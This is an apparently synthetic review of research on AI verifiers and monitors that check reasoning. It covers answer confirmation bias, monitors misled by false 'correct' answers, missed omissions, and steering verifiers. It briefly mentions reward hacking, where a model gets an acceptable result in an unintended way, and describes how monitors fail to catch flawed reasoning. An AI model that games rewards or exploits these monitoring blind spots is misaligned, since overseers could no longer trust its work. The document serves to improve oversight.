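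In one case, the unsteered verifier accepted the claim that (x − 16 + 100) − 25 equals x + 44. After steering, it redid the sum and correctly got x + 59, so it could evidently do the arithmetic but hadn't checked it the first time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the hidden state already leans towards a verdict before the verifier writes its analysis, which then mostly justifies that verdict. But they built the strictness direction from errors the verifier sometimes found without steering, so the method may not help with errors it never finds.

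Making a verifier stricter on every solution catches more errors but also rejects more sound work. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a small program that reads the hidden state and estimates whether the whole solution is right. Their full method steers towards strictness when the solution looks wrong and towards leniency when it looks right. On ProcessBench, this raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 69.9 to 72.3. On the harder problems in Hard2Verify, the gains were larger:

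| Verifier | First error found in flawed solutions | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be more critical | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be more critical and steered | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 90.5% | 31.4 |
| FARE-20B (gpt-oss-20B trained as a verifier) | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
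| FARE-20B, steered | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

Telling Qwen3-8B to be more critical and training gpt-oss-20B as a verifier both led the models to find more errors but also reject more sound solutions. Steering FARE-20B led it to find more errors and reject fewer sound solutions. A change in overall strictness can't improve both results, so the steering must have used the estimate of correctness to make the model stricter with solutions that were likely to be flawed. Even with steering, FARE-20B failed to find the first error in 63% of the flawed solutions, so correcting its strictness solved only part of the problem.

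### Newer models and other fields

Critics can go out of date quickly. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that verifiers trained on the output of older models generalise poorly to newer ones. They also report that recent general-purpose models such as Qwen3 find errors better than a much larger verifier built on an earlier generation of models. Models tend to overrate solutions by models stronger than themselves. The Self-Play Critic trained on solutions by models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would find errors in the work of today's strongest models. The game could use newer solvers without anyone labelling their steps, but Chen and colleagues did not test how well an updated critic would find those solvers' errors.

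Changes of field are even less well tested. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their critic only on mathematics, and Li and colleagues trained theirs only on medical explanations. Chi and Wang tested a change from formal logic to mathematics, and it worked poorly. None of these studies trained a critic on mathematics and then tested it on medical or legal arguments. Even within mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt written to make a verifier more critical on one test did not work well on another.

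A critic can also change the errors it will face. Balcan and colleagues consider a generator that responds to a verifier's feedback. If the verifier wrongly rejects a sound step, the generator may try another approach and make a kind of error that was rare in the verifier's training data. They prove that, in some cases, a verifier trained only on records of a generator working with an expert will accept wrong steps far more often than one trained on what the generator writes in response to that verifier's own verdicts. The gap grows with the complexity of the set of possible verifiers. Developers who use a critic to guide another model would therefore benefit from continuing to train the critic on the reasoning that model writes in response.

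## Correct answers that hide flawed reasoning

A pupil asked to work out (−8) − (−5) might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer is −3. That answer is right, but the rule is wrong because it also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

A checker can easily miss this mistake if they only solve the problem themselves and approve any solution with the same answer. That method catches the faulty cosine solution from earlier, because a checker who gets 152 will see that 28 is wrong, but it can't catch the pupil's false rule, because the two answers match.

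The pupil's solution comes from *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), a study of AI tutors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) lists the same failure among the biases of AI judges, under the name "fallacy oversight". Yeadon and colleagues compare it to missing reward hacking, in which a model gets an acceptable result in a way its developers did not intend. A monitor that judges reasoning by its conclusion would approve both the flawed solution and the reward hack.

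### The trap in AI tutoring

Imran and Bulathwela used 20,964 expert-labelled answers and explanations that pupils had given on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Only 343, or 1.6%, combined a right answer with flawed reasoning, and 71% of those came from two of the 15 questions.

Two questions that hid misconceptions were (−8) − (−5) and solving A/10 = 9/15 for A. On the second, some pupils noticed that 9 − 3 = 6 and stopped there, and 6 happens to be the right answer. Pupils who misunderstand equations rarely get the right answer to 2y = 24, so that question almost never hid a misconception.

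Whether the false rule gives the right answer therefore depends on the numbers in the question. If the question asked for (−5) − (−8) instead, pupils using the rule would get a wrong answer. Imran and Bulathwela recommend checking, before using a question, whether common mistakes also lead to the right answer.

They then tested how well models detected the flawed reasoning in 61 of these cases:

| Model | Flawed reasoning detected behind right answers | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged |
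|---|---|---|
| T5-small, trained on Eedi answers | 57% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 45% |

T5-small detected 98% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers, so it had mostly learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its training data did little to teach it more, because about 97% of the right answers in the dataset came with sound reasoning. A model that treated every right answer as sound would rarely be wrong.

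Gemini 3 Flash did much better, but the flaws are so rare that it would still raise about four false alarms for each flaw it found. With only 61 cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 91%. In a second test, on model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, it detected 93.5% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with right answers.

### How often models are right for bad reasons

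On harder problems, a larger share of right answers comes with flawed reasoning. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers (16%) contained a real error. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, put the share at 20% to 40% for three models solving mathematics problems, although another model judged the reasoning and may have made mistakes. They also trained a model in the usual way, by rewarding it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed around 30%.

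A right answer can survive bad reasoning in several ways, which *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) groups into four types:

- The error doesn't affect what the question asks. A model finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for |x|.
- The model applies an operation without checking that it is allowed, and gets away with it.
- The method is wrong but gives the right number for these particular values, as with the pupil's subtraction.
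- After some confused steps, the right answer simply appears. The paper calls this a "miracle step".

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school problems in which a program can check every step, so they didn't need a judge. Although they trained small models only on valid solutions, 31.6% of the models' right answers on the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid solutions contained no arithmetic mistakes, but used a quantity that didn't belong in the calculation. For example, a solution might add the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in a manatee, when both are 21. All answers in these problems are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so invalid reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by chance than in ordinary mathematics.

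The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, had security experts read models' explanations of flaws in software. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with made-up or unverifiable claims. In one example, a program used memory after releasing it. The model correctly named this type of flaw but, because of an outdated comment in the code, identified the wrong line as the cause. An engineer who trusted the explanation could change that line and leave the real flaw in place.

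### Planted flaws behind right answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test that defeats the shortcut. Their Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset contains 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems, each with a planted flaw and an unchanged final answer. There are four kinds of flaw:

- *Circular reasoning*: a model rewrote the solution so that it asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.
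- *Missing premise*: the question no longer contains a fact that the solution uses.
- *Shuffled steps*: the steps appear in random order, so some use results that come later.
- *Missing step*: the solution lacks a step that it needs. In one case, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that the stops are 25 miles apart.

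People and models graded solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as accurate if it was 3 for a sound solution or less than 3 for a flawed one. Two control sets contained sound solutions with right answers and flawed solutions with wrong ones. The nine models ranged from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The 195 people were American adults with at least a high school education. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

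| Task | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problems | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Accepting sound solutions | 83.1% | 90.5% to 96.6% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with wrong answers | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with right answers | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

In the last row, o1 scored lowest and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. GPT-5 scored 51.6%. Every model was far worse at grading these solutions than at solving problems, while people were only 6.3 percentage points worse.

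The comparison favors people in one respect, because they saw only school problems, while slightly more than half of the models' flawed solutions came from harder competition problems, on which the models did worse.

People were also more inclined to reject solutions, including 17% of the sound ones. Their rejection rates for flawed and sound solutions give a d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, of about 1.6. GPT-5 caught far fewer flaws but rejected less than 10% of sound solutions, which puts its d′ between 1.35 and 1.9, about the same as people's. Claude Fable 5 was clearly better, at 2.3 or more. A high threshold for rejecting solutions doesn't fully explain the flaws the models missed, because the same models rejected nearly all the flawed solutions with wrong answers. A right answer made the models much more lenient but changed people's accuracy by only about six points.

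### Which flaws get through

Most of the models recognised circular reasoning, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. People were close to chance on missing steps too. Sun and colleagues report exact detection rates by flaw for three models whose internal workings they also studied:

| Planted flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% | 88% | 100% |
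| Missing premise | 68% | 63% | 73% |
| Shuffled steps | 23% | 17% | 50% |
| Missing step | 41% | 14% | 38% |

Some of these failures may reflect different standards for what counts as an error. A reader can easily supply the missing subtraction in the cycling problem, and Yeadon and colleagues would not count an omitted justification as an error. The grading instructions warned against "logical leaps", but none of the six graded examples showed a missing step.

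Failing to penalize shuffled steps is harder to excuse, because one of the examples with a grade of 1 had that flaw. GPT-5.4 still gave full marks to a solution that added up a man's viewing hours before calculating them. It called the order "somewhat scrambled" but found no real logical flaw.

Even process reward models had the same weakness. Sun and colleagues tested three, and one model built to make judgements. The four rejected 70% to 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 42% to 68% of those with right answers. On missing steps, they scored between 18% and 49%.

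Sun and colleagues conjecture that the way developers label training data may be partly to blame. Labelling software, like the Self-Play Critic's filter, often judges a step by how frequently a solver goes on to reach the right answer. A strong solver can fill in a missing step, so the flawed solution gets a good label.

### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues argue that models approve these solutions partly because the right answer biases them, an effect they call answer confirmation bias. They first looked at what the models wrote while grading. Models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then either overlooked the flaw or explained it away. In the cycling problem, DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution never used the 15 miles, but assumed the student had done the subtraction "internally".

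This evidence is fairly rough. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the models' reasoning into categories, and people who checked 100 cases agreed with it about three quarters of the time. Some cases are also debatable. In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution uses a lot of invented jargon to assert that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. But the solution does include a valid check of the answer, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, even though it doesn't show how to find the answer.

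An experiment on four models with openly available weights gives stronger evidence. It used flawed solutions that the models had accepted:

1. The researchers changed only the final answer, for example from 20 to 21.
2. They ran the model on the changed text and recorded its hidden states at the position of the answer.
3. They ran the model on the original text, but replaced its hidden states at the answer with the recorded ones. The text still ended in 20, while the model processed it much as if it ended in 21.

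The swap changed the verdict from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the answer in the text had a similar effect. The right answer was therefore one cause of the approvals.

However, a model can change its verdict without finding the planted flaw. After one swap, GPT-oss-20B rejected an algebra solution because a coefficient in the final answer was wrong, but it didn't object to the empty reasoning, so it was still judging the solution by its final answer. In the remaining 14% to 48% of cases, models continued to approve solutions with flawed reasoning even though the answer now appeared wrong too.

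The models' hidden states often contained more information than their verdicts. Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. It recognised 84% to 93% of the solutions with shuffled steps as flawed, while the three models in the table rejected 17% to 50% of them. For missing premises, the probe did little better than the models. Models may therefore need to judge disordered reasoning more strictly and get better at detecting missing premises.

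The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the bias comes from rewarding models for right answers during training, which gives them practice at producing and confirming answers but little at judging arguments. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did noticeably better than the other models on shuffled steps and missing premises, so some developers may already have found a partial fix.

### Giving monitors the right answer

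Yeadon and colleagues tested whether monitors check reasoning better when they know the right answer, using their 237 physics solutions, whose errors were natural. Each of the eight monitors judged the solutions first without the answer and then with an answer labeled in the prompt as known to be correct. The prompt also included a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

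| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all solutions | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Errors caught, 83 solutions with wrong answers | 65% | 95% |
| Errors caught, 24 solutions with right answers | 52% | 44% |

Having the answer made the monitors look much better overall, but the improvement in catching errors came from the solutions with wrong answers. A program that only compared answers would reach a balanced accuracy of 88.8% across all the solutions, which is higher than the monitors' average, yet it would miss all 24 errors in solutions with right answers.

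The drop from 52% to 44% could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise, which makes a large benefit unlikely. Among solutions with right answers, knowing the correct answer mainly made monitors more likely to approve. They accepted more of the sound solutions and caught fewer of the flawed ones, and their balanced accuracy hardly changed (58.6% without the answer and 59.7% with it).

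In another condition, monitors had to give a verdict before seeing the answer. The researchers then showed each monitor its verdict and the answer, and let it revise the verdict. Monitors flagged 94% of the solutions with wrong answers that they had previously passed, but only 18% of the flawed solutions with right answers that they had previously passed.

Some monitors also withdrew correct criticisms after seeing the answer. Yeadon and colleagues had the monitors reconsider without the answer too, to account for changes of mind caused simply by being asked again. Compared with reconsidering without the answer, seeing it led monitors to withdraw their flags 41 percentage points more often on sound solutions, where withdrawing was right, and 19 points more often on flawed solutions with right answers, where it was a mistake.

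Committing first may still be better. Monitors that did so caught 49% of the errors behind right answers, compared with 44% when they saw the answer from the start. They also identified the exact step that was wrong more often across all the flawed solutions (42% against 38%). The first difference is about one case in 24, so it is only weak evidence.

### What the 24 cases can show

Most of the 24 errors did not undermine the argument for the answer. Eight were false starts or mistakes that the model later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the result. The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. In one of them, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute adds mass to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but the reason it gave was that the amplitude falls, and amplitude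 is a different quantity from frequency.

A monitor that ignored a repaired mistake may have judged reasonably, even though the labelling rules counted this as a miss. The labels for these cases are also less certain. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24, and the reviewers may have overlooked subtle errors because they knew the right answers.

In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on these 24 cases, Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven monitors that each wrong answer was correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. In 177 instances, a monitor had named the exact error without help. Monitors approved the solution in 98 of those instances when told that its wrong answer was correct, compared with 2 when given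 the true answer.

False answers misled better monitors too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of flawed solutions when given no answer but 19% when given the false one. The researchers also paired 50 sound solutions with wrong answers presented as correct. Monitors then flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step in the middle of the solution.

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that trusting an answer labelled as correct isn't irrational, but 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined closely had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. A model that reproduces such an answer could get approval for both the answer and the faulty argument behind it.

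### A full reference solution

A reference solution lets a checker compare the steps as well as the final answer. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether this helps models locate the first error in solutions with wrong answers. On school problems, Llama 3.1 405B found the first error 50% of the time without a reference solution and 62% with one. On competition problems, its accuracy rose from 24% to 40%.

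Comparing a student's solution with a reference solution is difficult when the two take different routes. In one problem, a space station has three identical cylinders and 72 rooms, and the student must find the total number of kitchens. The reference solution divides 72 by 3 and finds 5 kitchens per cylinder, or 15 in all. The student writes an equation with x kitchens per cylinder and correctly finds that x is 5, but gives 5 as the total. Only the student's last step is wrong, but hardly any of the steps match the reference solution.

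Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had the model first write a corrected version of the student's solution, using the same method, and then compare the two. This raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on competition problems to 48%.

The method can also produce correct answers that hide flawed reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve problems, often left the student's error in place and added new false steps so that the "corrected" solution ended in the right number. With these corrections as a reference, it located only 19% of errors on school problems, down from 45% without any reference, even though it could solve most of the problems itself. Across all the models, whether a model could solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it could locate the error.

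These models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on many tasks. Still, the results show that a checker can know a solution is wrong, and even see a correct one, without being able to find the error.

### Removing the shortcut from training and tests

Checkers can keep relying on the shortcut as long as it gives good results. Suppose a checker rejects a solution only if the answer is wrong, and always knows the right answer:

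| Share of flawed solutions with right answers | Flawed solutions caught | Sound solutions accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 22%, as in the physics study | 78% | 100% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Many ways of planting errors produce something close to the first row. Chi and Wang's program, for example, recalculates every step after the planted one, so the error will usually reach the answer. A critic trained on such solutions could score well by checking only the final answer, without learning to check steps. To make this shortcut useless, a training set would need sound and flawed solutions that all end in the right answer.

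Ding and colleagues trained a critic on a set of this kind. They collected solutions from several models, kept only those with right answers, and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, mark the first error in each flawed one. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with rewards for its verdict and for how close it came to the error. For a flawed solution that the critic recognises as flawed,

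reward = 1 − (distance between the named step and the true step) ÷ (number of steps)

If the error is in step 3 of 10, a critic that names step 3 gets a reward of 1, one that names step 8 gets 0.5, and one that calls the solution sound gets −1. The extra 0.5 for naming the right step makes guessing less rewarding, because a critic that says "flawed" without finding the error will usually name the wrong step.

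The trained critic improved substantially, both on right-answer solutions and on ProcessBench, which includes wrong answers. Ding and colleagues then used it to penalise flawed reasoning while training other models. Those models produced fewer right answers with flawed reasoning and solved more problems correctly. But the critic's labels came from Qwen3-32B, which may itself have answer confirmation bias. A clearer test would train two critics on the same kinds of error, one using solutions with right answers and the other using solutions with wrong answers.

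The same idea could apply to errors planted for human raters, though none of these studies tried it. Trainers could often make an ordinary erroneous example defeat the shortcut by changing a number. If the cosine problem asked about cos 630° instead of cos 568°, the solution would subtract 360° to get cos 270°, use the false identity to get cos(−90°), and conclude that n = 90. This answer is right because cos 270° and cos 90° are both 0, so a rater would have to notice the false identity itself.

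Some sound solutions in such a set should use the same pompous language as the circular ones, so that style doesn't give the flaws away. Raters and critics also need to know in advance whether a missing step counts as an error. Some flawed solutions should end in wrong answers, since flawed reasoning in real work can lead to either a right or a wrong answer.

For tests, Yeadon and colleagues recommend withholding the answer and reporting results separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. Companies that give raters an answer key could also withhold it until the rater has recorded a verdict. The physics results suggest this might preserve some correct criticisms, but those results come from AI monitors and a handful of cases.

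Another approach makes individual claims easier to check. Hu and colleagues had models record their analysis of a program in fixed fields, such as which line releases memory and which line uses it afterwards. Software can then check many of these claims against the code, regardless of the final verdict, and leave only questions of meaning to a language model. This exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that an AI judge had missed when reading ordinary prose. The fixed format also let the researchers plant errors automatically and test how many a judge would catch. The method works for programs because memory operations follow known rules, and it would be harder to apply to arguments whose steps don't fit a standard form.

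## Kinds of error that stay hard to catch

A checker can compare a false step with the problem or with the other steps, but has nothing to compare when a step is missing. This may be why people and models both did badly on missing steps in the solutions that Sun and colleagues tested, although those solutions also had right answers, which may have reassured the reader. An experiment on moral reasoning compares omissions more directly with other kinds of error.

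### Omissions, contradictions and fabrications

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 American online workers a picture of a social situation, a short description, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning, and annotators checked that it was sound. The researchers left some of these chains of thought alone and planted one error in each of the others:

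- *Omission*: they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- *Contradiction*: they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- *Fabrication*: they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

Each person read one chain and said whether it contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the AI with similar judgements. The table also includes d′, calculated using the false-alarm rate from the clean chains.

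| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

By this measure, people were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other two kinds of error. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference. A missing premise isn't obviously a factual or logical error, so some people may have noticed the gap and still answered no.

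People also judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. Half of the chains ended in a verdict that didn't match the dataset's label. When the verdict matched, people flagged 4% of clean chains and 31% of chains with an omission. When it didn't, they flagged 27% and 48%. Flags rose at least as much for clean chains as for chains with an omission, so most of the extra flags on omissions probably came from people who disliked the verdict rather than noticed the omission.

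Six AI models that can read images had the same weakness. Asked the same question, they caught 30% to 68% of omissions, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of fabrications. In a repeat with five checks of each chain, the average check caught 28.4% of omissions. Five independent checks at that rate would have caught about 81% of omissions at least once, but the five checks together caught only 42%.

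Omissions also seem to be common in reasoning that nobody has altered. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for errors in reasoning chains that the six models wrote for 200 scenarios. Omissions were the most frequent type, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. That figure is hard to reconcile with a smaller check in the same paper, in which only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains contained any error. The labelling instructions also produced flags on 20% of clean chains, so some of the omissions may be false alarms. However, two annotators who reviewed a sample agreed with 92% of the labels.

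### The effect of a confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how sure the AI sounded. They reworded the chains with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral terms such as "likely", or confident phrases such as "it is evident that". People flagged 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the AI hardly changed.

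These averages appear to include the clean chains, because people flagged about 58% of the flawed ones. A confident tone may have made people more willing to accept any chain without making them worse at telling clean chains from flawed ones. But the drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording hid some errors. Practice material for raters could use confident wording in both clean and flawed solutions, so that raters learn to ignore it.

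### Errors of syntax and errors of meaning

In programming, a syntactic error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the rules of the language. A semantic error, such as a loop that skips the last item in a list, leaves code that looks well formed but does the wrong thing. Beege and colleagues gave 128 students worked examples containing syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither.

The novice students corrected the syntactic errors fairly accurately, and this accuracy was associated with better learning. They rarely detected the semantic errors, which had no measurable effect on what they learned. Learners can't explain or correct an error they never find, which fits the earlier finding that weaker students of probability benefited from errors only when someone had marked them.

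Programming tools already catch most syntactic errors, so training on those alone isn't enough. Raters need practice with the semantic errors that beginners tend to miss. One way to provide it is to start with errors that are marked and explained, then remove the marks as raters improve. *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same progression for logical errors in mathematics but does not test it.

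### Logical errors in mathematics

Luo and colleagues asked 16 pupils at a selective high school in Shanghai to think aloud while they checked three flawed pieces of mathematics. Eight were very strong at the subject, and six of those had won prizes in a national competition. The other eight were average for the school.

One problem asks for the smallest value of 1/x + 2/y, where x and y are positive and x + y = 1. The flawed solution relies on the rule that a + b is at least 2√(ab) for positive numbers, with equality only when a = b. It uses the rule twice:

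1. Since x + y = 1, the rule gives 1 ≥ 2√(xy), so xy is at most 1/4.
2. The rule also gives 1/x + 2/y ≥ 2√(2/(xy)).
3. Because xy is at most 1/4, the right-hand side is at least 2√8, or 4√2. The smallest value is therefore 4√2, about 5.66.

Every inequality here is true, but 1/x + 2/y never reaches the lower bound of 4√2. Equality in step 1 requires x = y, equality in step 2 requires y = 2x, and no positive numbers satisfy both. The real minimum is 3 + 2√2, about 5.83. The solution is missing a check that some pair of numbers reaches the bound.

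All eight strong pupils found this error. Five of the average pupils found it, four could explain it, and two could write a correct solution. One strong pupil first solved the problem by another method, ignoring the given solution, then saw that the results differed and found the conflicting conditions, all in 75 seconds. Over 345 seconds, an average pupil went through the calculations twice, remarked that something felt "strange", and decided that the solution was right.

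Readers who know that a conclusion is false don't always find the error behind it. Another task was a "proof" that 5 is greater than 16. It starts from two true statements, log(1/4) > log(1/5) and 2 > 1, and multiplies them to get log(1/16) > log(1/5). The multiplication is invalid because the logarithms are negative. Only two of the eight average pupils found the mistake, although everyone could see that the conclusion was absurd. The study included no correct solutions, so it can't show whether the strong pupils would have reported errors in those too.

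University students have struggled with similar judgements. In an experiment by Selden and Selden, described in Weber (2008), eight undergraduates judged whether several arguments proved that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Their first verdicts were no better than chance. In another experiment, Alcock and Weber showed 13 undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but Luo and colleagues report that only two of the six gave a reasonable explanation of what was wrong. The detection rate would be 46% if every rejection counted, but 15% if a reasonable explanation were also required.

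A flawed proof can consist entirely of true statements. Suppose someone states that √n increases with n and concludes that √n grows without limit. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't follow from the first, since 1 − 1/n also increases with n and never exceeds 1. To catch the error, a reader has to work out the general rule the argument relies on, that anything which keeps increasing grows without limit, and notice that it is false. Mathematicians call such a rule a warrant, and proofs often leave it unstated.

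Luo and colleagues summarise an eye-tracking study that compared 18 undergraduates with 12 mathematicians. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were searching for the warrant connecting the lines. The undergraduates paid more attention to surface features. Even the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid.

### Critical errors and justification gaps

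A checker also has to decide how serious a gap is. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that includes this decision and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One prompt has a language model write a proof, and another has it check the proof and list the problems. The model then revises the proof and checks it again. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks.

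The checking prompt divides problems into two classes:

| | Critical error | Justification gap |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A false statement or a fallacy that breaks the chain of reasoning | A step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete |
| Example | Concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D | Stating a result that needs a proof without giving one |
| What the checker does next | Skips the steps that depend on the error and checks the independent parts | Assumes that the conclusion is true and checks the rest |

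With this rule, the checker can still examine the rest of the proof after finding an early gap. The rule also helps the writer decide what to do about each problem, since a gap may need only a few more lines while a critical error may invalidate the whole approach.

Huang and Yang treat a major gap that nobody can repair as fatal to a proof. They doubt that minor gaps have a clear definition, because what one reader calls a gap another may call a concise argument. They did not measure the checker's error rates, but in their experience it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes reported gaps in steps that a mathematician would find nearly trivial.

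*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found the opposite tendency in four smaller models. When Madiraju removed a necessary calculation from solutions to school mathematics problems, the models still accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Huang and Yang told their checker to reject any proof with an unjustified step, whereas Madiraju asked only whether the answer followed. As he notes, a judge can reasonably accept a solution if the missing step is easy to infer from the rest.

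### How critics' scores differ by field

Most of these tests concern mathematics, and critics may do better or worse in other subjects. Recchia and colleagues tested whether eight models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, could identify the errors that experts had described in the *FindTheFlaws* solutions and arguments.

| Material | Errors correctly identified by the best model | Comparison |
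|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Graduate-level science | 69% | 79% (o3, shown a correct solution) |
| Mathematics | 87% | 91% (o3, shown a correct solution) |
| Law | 82% | 59% (experts) |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Arguments about Python programs | 77% | 60% (experts) |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but the wrong reason | 40% | 26% (experts) |

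Scores were fairly similar across most fields. They were by far the lowest for arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason, so the type of error mattered more than the subject. Human experts also did badly on these arguments and often disagreed about what the errors were, so part of the difficulty may come from the labels.

Differences between the subjects are hard to interpret because the errors came from different sources. The medical exam errors were models' own mistakes, while experts deliberately wrote the flawed science solutions, which may be why science looks harder. In law, Lojban and surgery, the models judged one sentence at a time, so they had less text to search. Another AI model decided whether each description of an error matched the expert's.

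The science questions also showed a difference between judging solutions and explaining errors. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but it was worse at saying what the error was. When o3 could see a correct solution next to the flawed one, it identified more errors than any model did without that help, so the models were missing errors they could have recognised.

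### Why omissions escape notice

One possible reason omissions are hard to catch is that they leave no text to attract attention. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this without reasoning problems. Models received a poem, a list of numbers or a set of code changes, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and had to identify the missing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that combines the share of missing lines it found with the share of its answers that were right. Three models scored at least 86% when asked to find inserted lines instead, but did far worse on missing ones.

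Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of a text as it processes each part. A deleted line leaves the model nothing to draw on. When they put a marker in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed where lines were missing.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a more practical way to give the checker something to look for. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and either removed a fact or added or altered one. An AI judge then read the transcript and the note. Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note lower than the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

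Rewording the prompt, optimising it with software and asking the judge eight times did not make these judges usable on single notes. They improved when they first had to list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. Among ordinary judges with false alarm rates under 10%, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of accurate ones (d′ about 0.1). One system that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of accurate ones. A single prompt that asked for the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. With the single prompt, the judge did little better than chance unless it had room to reason.

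These results support the idea that checkers need something concrete to look for, but even the better method missed 63% of the omissions. It also failed when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. Someone checking a consultation note can make the list from the transcript, but someone checking a proof has to work out what the proof needs.

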